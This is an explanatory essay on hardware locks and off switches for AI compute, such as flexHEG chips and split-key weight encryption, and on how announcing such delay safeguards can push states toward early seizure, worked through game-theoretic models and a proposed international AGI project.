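# When delay safeguards on AI compute provoke early seizure and crisis instability

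## How a delay can provoke the seizure it is meant to prevent

AI compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence systems. A large project uses thousands of specialised chips in data centres that consume a great deal of electricity. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, this bulk is one reason compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI, because outsiders can detect a large project and whoever controls a physical chip can keep others from using it. Several proposals build on this and would stop any one state from using large stocks of chips alone, by spreading keys, licences or off switches among several parties. Each party would be a keyholder, able to stop the chips from running either by withholding its consent or by switching them off.

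A lock like this is a delay safeguard. It slows a party that wants to use the chips on its own, but it cannot stop that party forever. The host state, where the chips are located, can have its engineers work on breaking the lock, or it can manufacture chips without one. Whether the delay makes a power grab less likely therefore depends on what the delayed party does before and during the delay.

Seizing compute, which here means taking control of it against the rules and without the other keyholders' consent, could bring a large advantage. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, describe the extreme fear that a state that alone possessed powerful AI might design new weapons, mount devastating cyberattacks and gain a lasting ability to get its way against every rival. They doubt that the technology would deliver all this, but add that rivals may act on the perception. Timing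 matters because AI speeds up AI research. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that a small early lead could grow until nobody else can catch up. A host state with such hopes or fears might seize the compute on its soil, and a faction inside the state, such as a group of officers or a security service, might seize it from its own government.

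### The kinds of lock

The simplest lock requires approval from several parties. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls this multiparty control, in which the chips for a large training run (the computation that produces a new AI model) start work only once every party has cryptographically approved the job. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) allows for permission from either all of a set of governments or a majority of them, and Aarne and Petrie extend the principle to AI chips whose rules only several states together can change.

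An expiring licence lets a chip run for a fixed time or a fixed number of calculations. In the scheme of *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), the chip shuts down or slows severely when that allowance is gone and the regulator has not issued a new one. An owner controls what information reaches the chip, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* points out, and so could block a command to stop. But blocking messages does not stop a licence from expiring, so the owner would have to forge a renewal, which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* treats as a key risk.

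A dependable remote off switch therefore works by requiring a licence that somebody can decline to renew. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building the switch into the chip as thousands of independent security blocks. Each block controls logic the chip needs to function, so an attacker would have to defeat a great many of them. Cloud companies already have a cruder version, since they can suspend a customer's account. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that this power doesn't extend to machines the customer owns.

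Split encryption protects the model instead of the chip. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. The owners can encrypt this file and divide the key into shares, so that nobody can read the weights until enough holders of the shares cooperate. This protection can fail all at once, because anyone who copies the weights after a legitimate decryption keeps them permanently. Aarne and Petrie think a single compromised device may be enough to extract a model from a controlled system.

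Most of these devices do not exist yet. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) cites a finding that hardware enforcement still consists largely of policy proposals, with few designs that a chipmaker could build. The closest existing equivalent is the coded lock on a nuclear weapon. Patell and Guest take it as a sign that credible locks on weapons are feasible, but they caution that the codes restrain an individual who might launch without authority and leave the military as a whole free to use its weapons. That reservation matters because a lock on a host state's chips has to restrain the state itself.

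### What delay buys and what it can set off

Delay is supposed to give other states time to respond. Aarne and Petrie argue that if a chip-making state wanted to leave an agreement by producing unlocked chips, its exit would be gradual and would give others "a chance to react". Other states could protest, impose sanctions, restart their own programmes or threaten force, and a government that expects such a response may never try to leave.

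The time the others have to respond is not fixed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that have agreed to pause AI development, and calculates response time as the time a country needs to catch up minus the time needed to restart paused work. Catch-up time falls towards zero as the installed stock of chips grows, so response time can disappear even while one country's visible lead over the other stays the same. On this model, the few months a lock adds have to make up for a growing loss of response time.

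Three reactions can defeat the delay's purpose. One is early seizure, in which the host state expects a lock and takes the compute before the lock takes effect.

Another is hidden capacity, meaning compute that a state builds or stores outside the lock's reach. Aarne and Petrie list secret manufacture of unlocked chips, stockpiles of chips that the rules exempt, and the diversion of locked chips to a secret data centre where technicians can tamper with them. A government might also report chips as lost. Any of these stocks would support a breakout, which is a quick attempt, open or secret, to regain full use of what the agreement restricts. The motive can be defensive, since a cautious government may want insurance against a hostile veto by the other keyholders. But an inspector who finds the chips cannot tell whether they are insurance or preparation for a breakout.

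The remaining reaction is to break the lock during a crisis. A host state that would have left the lock alone in ordinary years may break it during a confrontation because it believes the other keyholders are about to turn its chips off. Strategists call this use-it-or-lose-it pressure. Expiring licences add a deadline that both sides know. If the keyholders say they will not renew a three-month licence, the host has full use of its chips until the licence expires and none afterwards.

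Nuclear strategists faced this pressure first. They called its absence crisis stability, meaning that no party gains by moving first when conflict looks likely. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, a 1960 essay later reprinted in a journal, the economist Thomas Schelling (2005) wanted retaliatory forces that were less vulnerable and so "less in need of striking quickly". He thought the United States and the Soviet Union had a common interest in reducing the advantage of striking first, because that advantage makes war more likely even when both sides have it.

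But governments never wanted only stability. In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, the historian Francis Gavin (2026) recalls that in the same years Schelling advised President Kennedy to plan for nuclear use in Berlin as a way to raise the risk and bargain over it. Similarly, keyholders who accepted an off switch as insurance against seizure can also threaten to use it in an unrelated dispute, and a host that expects this has a reason to get rid of the switch.

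### Fear of the other side's next move

Preemptive action means acting first because another party seems about to act. Preventive action means acting now because one's own position will be worse later, even if no one else is about to act. Proof that a rival is not preparing a move therefore removes the reason for preemption, but a government that expects to be weaker next year still has a reason to act now.

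The standard account of the preemptive motive comes from a chapter in Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and finds an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. This is the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Schelling remarked that it has the same logical form as a partnership in which each partner might run off with the joint assets and suspects the other might too. Parties that share a data centre are in nearly the same position.

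In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a first version written for the defence think tank RAND, Schelling (1958) asked whether correct reasoning alone could make such fears multiply. In his model, each side values peace at 1, a simultaneous attack at 0, a successful surprise attack at *h* and being surprised at −*h*. Each side has some known probability of attacking when it should not, through irrationality, misjudgement or accident. A rational side holds back as long as the other's probability of such a mistaken attack is below 1 − *h*. If a successful surprise is worth half as much as peace, the limit is 50%.

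Fear between calculating players does not build up gradually. If the basic danger is below the limit for both players, second-order fear adds nothing to it, because each knows the danger is too small to justify attacking and knows that the other knows this. If the danger is above the limit for even one player, both attack at once.

Mutual fears of attack do build up when people are nervous, since my fright makes me more likely to shoot, which frightens you. Schelling found a more calculated version of this in warning systems. A more sensitive system misses fewer real attacks but raises more false alarms. A government that grows more afraid will make its system more sensitive. This makes the government more dangerous to its rival, which then adjusts its own system. The monitoring of locked chips could behave like this if keyholders cut off the licence at every sign of tampering. More sensitive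 monitoring would catch more real seizures, but it would also disable innocent hosts more often and make them more eager to find a way around it.

Not everyone accepts that fear compounds. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon cites Robert Powell's argument that it does not compound between rational adversaries. Fearon himself finds it farfetched that two states that both preferred peace would fail to settle the matter by talking. Schelling's own rational players do not spiral either, so the remaining dispute is over how closely governments in a crisis resemble them.

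In a footnote to his chapter, Schelling argues that a player who cannot change the other side's distrust may gain by visibly reducing his own capacity for surprise, even at his own expense. He compares this to two wary partners who keep separate padlocks on their vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. This comparison is the best case for spreading keys, but it depends on both padlocks already being on the door.

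### Fear of a worse position later

Fearon asked why states fight when war is costly and some settlement must therefore exist that would leave both sides better off. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which the settlement fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it once power has shifted.

Fearon illustrates preemptive war with two gunslingers. Each prefers peace to an open gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. In Fearon's model, no peace can hold if striking first rather than second raises a side's chance of winning by more than the combined costs of fighting, measured as a share of the stakes. Suppose a state wins 70% of the time by going first and 40% by going second, and war would cost the two sides together 20% of what they are fighting over. The 30-point advantage of going first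 exceeds that cost, so no division of the stakes is safe from a surprise attack.

A declining state can start a preventive war without expecting to be attacked. Its rising rival would gladly promise to keep its demands moderate, but once the rival is stronger, it will have both the means and the incentive to ask for more, and everyone can see this in advance. So the declining state fights while it can. In Fearon's account, it acts out of fear of the peace it would later have to accept, and this can happen even if both sides understand each other's motives perfectly.

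Fearon judged that preventive motives have been more common in history than the motive to gain an advantage by striking first. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the value of striking first, the military advantage of doing so became a concern only late in the crisis. German leaders had worried for longer about the growth of Russian power, and Russia could not commit itself to future restraint in the Balkans. Fearon thought this made Berlin much more willing to risk war, though he did not consider it the sole cause.

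Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that both varieties result from the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. To avoid conflict, the temporarily weak side must offer the strong side at least as much as it could take by force. Some of these concessions would come later, when the weak side has grown strong and will want to stop making them. If the shift is big enough, the weak side can't credibly promise enough, so the strong side uses its power while it has it.

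For patient states, those that value the future almost as much as the present, Powell's condition for preventive war reduces to

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*,

where Δ is the coming rise in the rival's chance of winning and *d* is the fraction of the stakes that fighting destroys. The left side is what a state gains by fighting now instead of later, and the right side is what the fighting costs. If war destroys a fifth of the stakes, a shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough. Preemption obeys the same formula, with the gap between striking first and being struck in place of Δ. A state that declines to shoot first hands its rival the opportunity to do so, and Powell treats that gift as a shift of power like any other. He found the mechanism at work in models of coups and civil wars as well, so it covers the faction inside a state along with the state itself.

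If keyholders announce a lock before switching it on, they schedule a shift of power. The host state can seize the chips it hosts fairly easily before the lock takes effect, but will find it hard afterward. The other keyholders may sincerely promise to use the lock only in emergencies, but once it is on they will have new leverage over the host, and no court can hold them to the promise. Fearon allows one solution, which is for the side gaining power to give some of it away, as European states once did by letting rivals make compensating gains in territory. Keyholders could do the same if they had something to hand over in advance that they could not take back.

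### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. They show how the parts fit together and estimate nothing about any real state.

A host state can seize the compute on its territory now, or wait and decide later. It values success at 100 and failure at −60, so seizure is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 60 = 36 with a 60% chance of success and −12 with a 30% chance. Peace with the other keyholders is worth 50 to it without a crisis and 0 with one, and the chance of a crisis is 40%.

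Without a lock, a state that waits keeps its 50 if times stay calm. If a crisis comes, peace is worth nothing, but the state can still seize and get 36. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 36 = 44.4, more than the 36 from seizing now, so the state waits and seizes only in a crisis.

Suppose the keyholders announce a lock that will cut the odds of a successful seizure to 30%. Once it is in force, seizure in a crisis would be worth −12, so the state would not attempt it and would get 0. This lowers the value of waiting to 0.6 × 50 = 30. Seizing today is still worth 36, so the state seizes today. If the lock had been in force from the start, seizure would be worth −12 at every moment and the state would never attempt it.

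| | Seizing now | Waiting | What the state does | Chance of a seizure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lock | 36 | 44.4 | Waits; seizes if a crisis comes | 40% |
| Lock announced, not yet in force | 36 | 30 | Seizes now | 100% |
| Lock already in force | −12 | 30 | Never seizes | 0% |

The last two rows differ only in the lock's date; the state's character, its hopes and the lock itself are the same. A lock provokes seizure when seizing is easier now than it will be later, because the state then has a reason to act before the chance passes. A barrier that is equally high at all times removes that reason, but it may still be too low. If a lock already in force left the odds of success at 50%, seizure would be worth 20, and the state would wait in calm times but seize in a crisis. To prevent seizure in a crisis as well, the lock has to push the odds below 37.5%, where seizing has a negative value.

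The announcement backfires only if a crisis is likely enough. If *c* is the chance of a crisis, waiting under an announced lock is worth 50 × (1 − *c*), which drops below 36 when *c* exceeds 28%. At a 20% chance of crisis, waiting is worth 40, so the state waits for the lock to arrive and never seizes afterwards. The announcement has then removed the 20% chance of a crisis seizure that existed without it. Unfortunately, governments are more likely to adopt such a lock when the risk of a crisis is high. Aarne and Petrie expect governments to adopt anything like their scheme only after becoming convinced that AI may be as dangerous as nuclear technology, and a period in which governments believe this is unlikely to be calm.

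The size of the coming change matters too. With the chance of a crisis back at 40%, an announced cut in the state's odds from 60% to 50% leaves waiting worth 38, so the state waits. Seizing at once becomes the better choice only if the future odds fall below about 47%. A secret stock of chips that kept the later odds at 50% despite the lock would therefore remove the reason to seize early, though the state would still seize if the crisis came. If inspectors found and removed the stock shortly before the lock took effect, the reason to seize at once would return.

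So far the state's only motive for seizing has been preventive. A rival who may seize first and leave the state with nothing adds a preemptive motive. With no lock, waiting is worth 44.4 multiplied by the chance that the rival holds off. This falls below 36, the value of seizing first, once the state puts the chance of the rival's move above about 19%, so even a modest fear of the rival can produce a preemptive seizure without a lock. The threshold has the same form as Schelling's: one minus the ratio of the value of going first to the value of peace.

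Announcing a lock makes the fear that a rival will move first more dangerous, even in the calmer case, with a 20% chance of crisis, where the announcement alone does no harm. Without a lock, the state moves at once if it puts the rival's chance of going first above about 24%. Once a lock is announced, 10% is enough, because the motive to act before the lock takes effect has already removed most of the margin that kept the state from acting out of fear of its rival. A lock already in force restores that margin, as long as the state would lose no more than 12 if the rival beat it. That is the average loss it would expect from attempting seizure with a 30% chance of success. If defeat meant subjugation, a loss of 40, say, a state facing a 40% chance of crisis would attempt seizure even against a lock that left it a 30% chance of success, once it put the chance of a rival strike above 60%.

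*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a related result for a race to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches human abilities in all areas. Reliable inspection calms the early stages, but near the end it shows the laggard exactly how close the leader is, and the laggard may then deploy an unsafe system in self-defence. The paper's remedy is to pair inspection with a share in the prize. In the example, the keyholders could keep the announced lock from provoking a seizure by raising the value of calm-time peace from 50 to anything above 60. This again runs into the commitment problem, because the host would have to believe that the payments would continue after the lock had closed.

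Real governments may not reason this way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives grounds for doubt about preventive war, because the leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to picture either attacking the other over an activity that looks harmless. That doubt applies to strikes across a border, but much less to a host state that sends soldiers into a data centre on its own soil, which is easier and is what a lock is meant to prevent. The paper also identifies miscalculation as a particular danger in a crisis, when leaders must decide quickly amid large amounts of machine-generated data. The example's 28% assumes a leader who knows the odds. A frightened leader may overestimate both the chance of a crisis and the strength of the lock, and each error favours seizing early.

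The locks that would work best also take a long time to come into effect after they are announced. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls development time a central unresolved constraint, since new chips take years to design and manufacture and even longer to replace the old ones. Petrie earlier proposed an off switch in the firmware (built-in software) of existing chips as the fastest option. His embedded security blocks are significantly more secure, but they require a coming generation of hardware.

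In the example, introducing the weaker lock first can keep the stronger one from provoking a seizure. If a firmware switch already in force has cut the odds of a successful seizure from 60% to 50%, seizing now is worth 20. The keyholders can then announce the hardware lock, which lowers the value of waiting to 30, and the state will still wait because 30 is more than 20. Any measure that brings the present odds below about 56% is enough. This order works only if the firmware switch arrives with little notice, because a state that sees the whole programme coming will compare the 36 it gets from seizing today with the 30 it gets from waiting.

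## AI chips whose rules only several states can change

The lock in the worked example takes effect once and stays in force. Aarne and Petrie describe one that several states have to keep renewing, so a new deadline arrives every few months. They call the design a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. They concluded that an agreement without locks might well hold better than one built on these chips.

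### How the rules reach the chip

A flexHEG device pairs each AI chip with a smaller chip called a guarantee processor. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a design in which the guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can read everything that goes in and out, and a tamper-proof enclosure seals both chips. The guarantee processor can issue signed statements about what the AI chip has done, such as how much computation went into a model, without revealing the model. It can also enforce rules, for instance by blocking a very large training run unless the model has passed certain safety checks.

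A verification-based agreement uses only the signed statements. The chips can run any workload, and a state that breaks the agreement or stops proving its compliance faces retaliation from the others. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block forbidden work, and no state can change the rules alone.

The chips need updates so that their rules can change as AI changes and engineers can repair faults. In Aarne and Petrie's basic configuration, a chip accepts an update only if every approver has signed it. The approvers would be major states or blocs, whose cryptographic keys go into the device at assembly. Unanimity protects each approver from rules aimed at it, but it also lets the one most tolerant of risk decide how strict the rules can be. Majority voting would avoid this, but a large state without enough votes to block a change would have to worry that the others might throttle the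 type of chip it relies on. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect large states to insist on a veto.

Every update expires, and the chip locks down if a clock on the device shows that the owner has not installed a new one in time. The first updates might last a month, so that engineers can patch bugs quickly, and later ones perhaps three months. The approvers could shorten the period again if AI began to change faster. Without forced updates, a state could delay installing stricter rules until its rivals had installed them, and would then be the only one able to break them. If the approvers cannot all agree on the next update, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the current one.

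A more mature version might fall back on a baseline ruleset instead of locking down. Small clusters could run any computation, and work the authorities had previously approved, such as running a model known to be safe, could continue indefinitely. Aarne and Petrie compare these guarantees to a bill of rights and expect them to be very hard to build into early versions.

### How far the technology has come

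No working flexHEG exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which rated twenty mechanisms in April 2026, placed flexHEG verification in its research and development category, for plausible mechanisms that lack a working prototype. It rated training runs that need several parties' signatures as speculative, and listed what to do when a signatory does not respond as an open question. It cites an estimate that chips that meter their own computation would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to deploy widely. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that older chips would meanwhile keep running for years with few or no guarantees.

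Legislators are considering much weaker measures. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a way to check where advanced chips are. In March 2026, the American semiconductor industry's association called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November, however, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported a congressman's claim that the chipmaker Nvidia had told him tracking was feasible. The draft avoids any suggestion of mandatory kill switches and leaves performance throttling until after a feasibility study, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. In August 2026, another think tank, IFP, was still recommending that government and industry form a consortium to build prototypes, test hardware and construct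 a fully verifiable data centre.

Verification that needs no special chip may arrive sooner. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a cryptographic fingerprint of all data entering and leaving an AI cluster. It estimates that even a cluster of 100,000 chips would send out only about 40 gigabytes a second, which off-the-shelf equipment can handle. Drafters of agreements already lean towards verification. Of the eight detailed proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared in *How to Catch a GPU*, seven include on-site inspectors, four include kill switches and three include licences enforced by the chip's firmware.

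### When a signature is missing

An expiry date may fall during a dispute unrelated to AI. If the approvers can agree on neither an update nor an extension, every flexHEG chip locks down, including those in countries with no part in the dispute. If governments become nervous in the last two weeks before each expiry, they will be nervous about 15% of the time with three-month updates and nearly half the time with one-month updates. The approvers would shorten the time between updates when AI was advancing fastest, which is also when governments would have the most to fear from losing their chips. As with any expiring licence, a state that expects a lockdown has a reason to break away before the date.

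The approvers could reduce this pressure by signing each extension long before the old update expires, leaving weeks to negotiate after a refusal. They could also make updates voluntary, so that owners would install only those that gave them more freedom, an arrangement Aarne and Petrie call a ratchet. This would remove the deadline, but the approvers could no longer tighten the rules when new dangers appeared or make owners fix faults.

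A deadline's effect depends largely on what happens when it arrives. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a pause with a scheduled end, after which both countries may resume development. If the pause ends before a secret programme could catch up, the cheat gains no decisive lead, so a nearby end date makes cheating less tempting. At a flexHEG deadline, both sides instead risk a shutdown.

The second danger is that an approver may hold the system hostage, by refusing to sign until the others give it something it wants. One remedy is to let few signatures suffice for an extension. But then an approver that has just agreed to stricter rules could secretly extend the old ones and keep using them in some of its data centres. With three approvers, the choice looks like this:

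| Signatures required for an extension | Refusals that force a lockdown | Approvers who must collude in a secret extension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |

The last two columns add up to one more than the number of approvers, so for a group of a given size, making hostage-taking harder makes cheating easier. A larger group makes both harder but takes longer to reach agreement. Aarne and Petrie suggest avoiding this tradeoff by keeping each approver's signing key in a device that numbers its signatures and will not issue two that conflict. If this worked, a single signature could safely keep everyone's chips running. They leave the details to further research.

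Some states may want to keep their veto as leverage. Countries that lag in AI could use it to press the leaders to slow down or share their technology, which Aarne and Petrie liken to a less explosive version of the threat of sabotage between AI rivals. A state that refuses to sign also loses its own chips, so the threat is most believable from a state that has few locked chips to lose or has built up a stock outside the rules.

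A state that has secretly freed its own chips from the rules loses nothing in a lockdown. It can refuse to sign an update, which stops its rivals' chips while its own keep running. If a majority can extend the current update, the rivals' chips stay on but remain bound by the current rules, and that state can still veto any update that would loosen those rules or repair the fault it used. Aarne and Petrie think the mere possibility of such a disadvantage could make a ruleset-based agreement unacceptable to important states. If one state seemed to be gaining this advantage, others might take drastic action to prevent it from becoming so powerful.

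The other approvers would have trouble telling an escape from ordinary stubbornness. Suppose they think there is a 5% chance that a certain state has escaped, that an honest approver refuses one update in ten, and that an escaped one always refuses. A single refusal then raises their estimate from 5% to about 34%. During a dispute, when honest approvers might refuse half the time, a refusal raises it only to about 10%. A refusal in a crisis therefore causes less suspicion than one in quiet times, but it also leaves less time to investigate.

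### When cooperation holds

Aarne and Petrie tested the stability of these agreements with a simple model of two rival states or blocs. Each side can keep to the agreement or secretly break it to gain a lead. Once one side discovers that the other has cheated, it abandons the agreement too, and an unrestricted race begins.

Cooperation has a value of 1. U(W) is the value of winning the race, measured on the same scale. P(doom) is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war or the loss of human control over AI. P(W|D) is the probability that a state wins the race if it was the first to defect. Losing the race and suffering the catastrophe both count as zero. Cooperation is stable if

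U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

The left side is what a state can expect from defecting first.

Aarne and Petrie set U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 0.1. Cooperation then holds only if P(W|D) is below 1 / (1.5 × 0.9), or 0.74, so a state would gain from defecting only if it put its odds of winning at about three to one or better. If the first defector wins with probability 0.6, defection is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.81 and cooperation holds, but at 0.8 defection is worth 1.08 and cooperation fails.

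The threshold depends heavily on U(W), the value a state places on winning. Aarne and Petrie estimate that a state that wanted only as much territory and as many resources as possible would have a U(W) between 2 and 10. At 2, the threshold drops to 0.56. At 10, it drops to 0.11, so an evenly matched race would look better than the agreement. They chose 1.5 as a compromise between such a state and one that cares only about keeping what it has. For P(doom), they drew on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median answer gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They reasoned that the risk without coordination must be higher.

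If the risk of catastrophe is high enough, a state is better off not defecting, even if it is certain to win. Aarne and Petrie give the cut-off as 1/U(W), but their own condition implies 1 − 1/U(W). For a U(W) of 1.5, this lowers the cut-off from two thirds to one third, which favours cooperation.

A leader may never join an agreement. With an 80% chance of winning the race, its expected payoff would be 1.08 from racing and 1 from an agreement. It would sign if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%, or if the other side's concessions raised the value of cooperation above 1.08.

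The value of cooperation can also fall after both sides have joined. Suppose that in a crisis a state sees a 30% chance that the other approvers will let its chips lock down, an outcome it values at zero. Cooperation is then worth 0.7 to it, less than the 0.81 it could still expect from defecting, so it defects.

| First defector's chance of winning | Value of defecting | If cooperation is worth 1 | If cooperation is worth 0.7 |
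|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.675 | Holds | Holds |
| 0.6 | 0.81 | Holds | Fails |
| 0.8 | 1.08 | Fails | Fails |

In the crisis, a state does better by defecting even if its chance of winning is only 52%. A baseline ruleset would reduce this incentive. If a chip on the baseline ruleset kept half the value of cooperation, the same 30% risk would lower the value of cooperating only to 0.85, and a state expecting 0.81 from defection would keep cooperating.

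### Why an agreement without locks may hold better

Aarne and Petrie lean toward the view that locks make an agreement less stable, even though locks stop a state from leaving overnight. Under a verification-based agreement, a state that discovers a defection can put its own chips to unrestricted use at once, so the first defector gains little and its chance of winning, P(W|D), stays near 0.5. Under a ruleset-based agreement, the first defector's rivals are still bound after it escapes, and they may need a long time to free their own chips. The defector can use that time to extend its lead. If quick retaliation keeps P(W|D) at 0.6 and slow retaliation lets it rise to 0.8, only the agreement without locks survives.

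In the main example in *Agreements Have a Clock*, compute grows throughout a pause, and cooperation can last until month 18.9 if a state that catches its rival cheating can restart its own programme immediately. If restarting takes one month, the limit falls to month 14.8, and if it takes two, to month 10.9. With a delay of just over five months, the agreement could not hold even at the start. States waiting for their own chips to be unlocked would face this kind of delay. The paper does not model locks, though, and a lock would also slow the cheat. Whether a lock helps depends on which side it delays more, and the cheat has the advantage of having prepared in secret.

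The speed of retaliation matters most between near equals. In the same model, a follower that is six months behind with much less compute needs 12 months to catch a paused leader. With equal compute, it needs only 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

Retaliation also has to be believable. In Aarne and Petrie's model, a side that is cheated always abandons the agreement, so a more dangerous race can only make cooperation more stable. They suggest that verification-based agreements might benefit from this. *Agreements Have a Clock* lets the cheated side choose whether to retaliate, and in that model a very dangerous race makes cooperation less stable. If a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, a leader that catches its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join in. The rival can foresee this, so no amount of monitoring will deter it. The threat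 becomes credible only after about six months of safety research during the pause have made a race survivable enough. The case for leaving chips unlocked is therefore strongest when a race would be dangerous enough to avoid, but not so dangerous that nobody would retaliate against cheating.

### The danger of a sudden race

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that unlocked chips have a serious drawback. Under a verification-based agreement, both sides keep large amounts of unrestricted compute that they could turn to forbidden uses as soon as the agreement collapsed. Aarne and Petrie call this a compute overhang and warn that it could lead to an extremely fast and dangerous race. A ruleset would slow the collapse because it would still bind most chips the day after.

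*five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, an essay by a co-author of a 2026 plan for a slowdown agreed between the United States and China, calls the compute that accumulates during such a deal "dry tinder". It warns that a collapse could leave the world in more danger than if there had been no slowdown. It also cites a colleague's estimate of about a 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously degrade within ten years. That estimate is a judgement about a hypothetical deal, but how a deal collapses would matter even if the chance were much lower. An agreement that fails half as often as another is still the worse choice if each failure is more than twice as likely to end in catastrophe.

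Aarne and Petrie also describe a case in which locks would be more stable. If a state could gain a decisive advantage by breaking the rules for a very short time, its rivals could not retaliate in time, whether or not their chips were locked. With near-real-time verification, the state would have to gain that advantage within hours, which Aarne and Petrie considered implausible in April 2025. Faster AI research would make this more plausible. IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to fully automate AI research by 2028, but finds it uncertain how much this would speed up progress.

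The two kinds of agreement can be combined. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the chips could block training of the most dangerous models outright, while states verified safety tests for the rest. Such a narrow ruleset would leave rivals free to respond in most areas, and a missed signature would matter less if the resulting expiry affected only the chips used for research.

### Testing the model's assumptions

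The condition for stability compares defecting with a guaranteed payoff of 1 for cooperating, so it ignores the fear that the other side may defect first. In Aarne and Petrie's payoffs, a state whose rival defects first receives U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × (1 − P(W|D)). If the first defector wins with probability 0.7, defecting first is worth 0.945 and being the second to defect is worth 0.405. The agreement meets the condition because 0.945 is less than 1, but a state that saw more than a 9% chance of its rival defecting first would do better to defect itself. If the first defector wins with probability 0.6, that threshold rises to 41%. Fast retaliation therefore helps the agreement meet the stability condition and also lets it withstand more suspicion.

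Losing is unlikely to be worth zero. Aarne and Petrie concede that a state would probably rather submit to human rivals than be destroyed by AI, and that this makes defection more tempting. If losing is worth 0.3, the threshold for the first defector's chance of winning falls from 0.74 to about 0.68, and if losing is worth 0.5, to about 0.61. *Agreements Have a Clock* includes an example in which waiting while a rival advances is worth 0.6, compared with 1 for a race, 2.5 for cooperation and 3.2 for a secret advance that goes unanswered. Cooperation is possible there only if monitoring costs no more than the countries gain from it.

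The two-player model leaves out much of what makes signatures dangerous. With three approvers, two can combine against the third. If one state cheats, a third power might join the injured side and lower the defector's chance of winning, or it might let the other two exhaust themselves in a race. Each additional state is also one more that could defect. If each had an independent 5% chance of defecting in a given year, the chance of at least one defection would be just under 10% with two states and about 14% with three.

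Finally, defection is a single choice in the model, whereas flexHEG approvers would face that choice at every update. Repetition can support cooperation, because a state that cheats today loses the benefits of many later periods of cooperation. But the states may also foresee a time when cooperation will fail. If both expect the first defector's chance of winning to rise from 0.6 this year to 0.8 next year, each knows that the other will want to defect next year, so each has a reason to defect this year, which is Powell's commitment problem again. The approvers could tighten verification before next year, but under a ruleset-based agreement, any change to the chips' rules would need the signature of the state planning to defect.

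## A shared AI project with off switches abroad, and rivals who might strike

Under a flexHEG agreement, each approver would run its own AI programme and restrain the others'. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that a group of democracies run a single programme together. Forethought, a research organisation, published the note on 26 January as work in progress, and its author expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The note defines AGI as a system that can do essentially every economically useful task that people can do, more cheaply than they can.

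The author models the project on Intelsat, the consortium through which governments built a shared satellite network. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are essential to making chips. Members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project. The author presumes that the United States would refuse to have China as a founder, but China could buy in later.

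### Who would hold the votes, the chips and the keys

The United States would have 52% of the votes and the other eight founders 15% between them. The remaining shares would go partly to countries that keep the rules and partly to buyers, including companies, which could not vote. Most questions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Enforcing the project's agreements counts as a major decision, so the others could not outvote the United States to punish it for breaking them.

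The draft treaty attached to the note is looser and requires only two thirds of the votes. If companies bought all of the 23% on sale and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, just over two thirds, and could take every major decision alone.

The other founders therefore rely on the hardware for protection. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to off switches. Forethought says the switches are meant to guard against defection by the United States, for example if it took full control of the data centres once the project had created AGI. For the same reason, the project would, if feasible, encrypt the model weights so that nobody could read them without the consent of six of the nine founders.

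A footnote suggests dividing the key with Shamir's secret sharing, a standard method. The key is the height at which a curve crosses the vertical axis, and each founder receives a different point on the curve. If the curve is a polynomial of degree five, any six points determine it, but five leave every possible key equally likely.

| | United States | Other eight founders |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | 52% | 15% |
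| Data centres | Half | Half |
| Shares of the key (six needed) | 1 | 8 |

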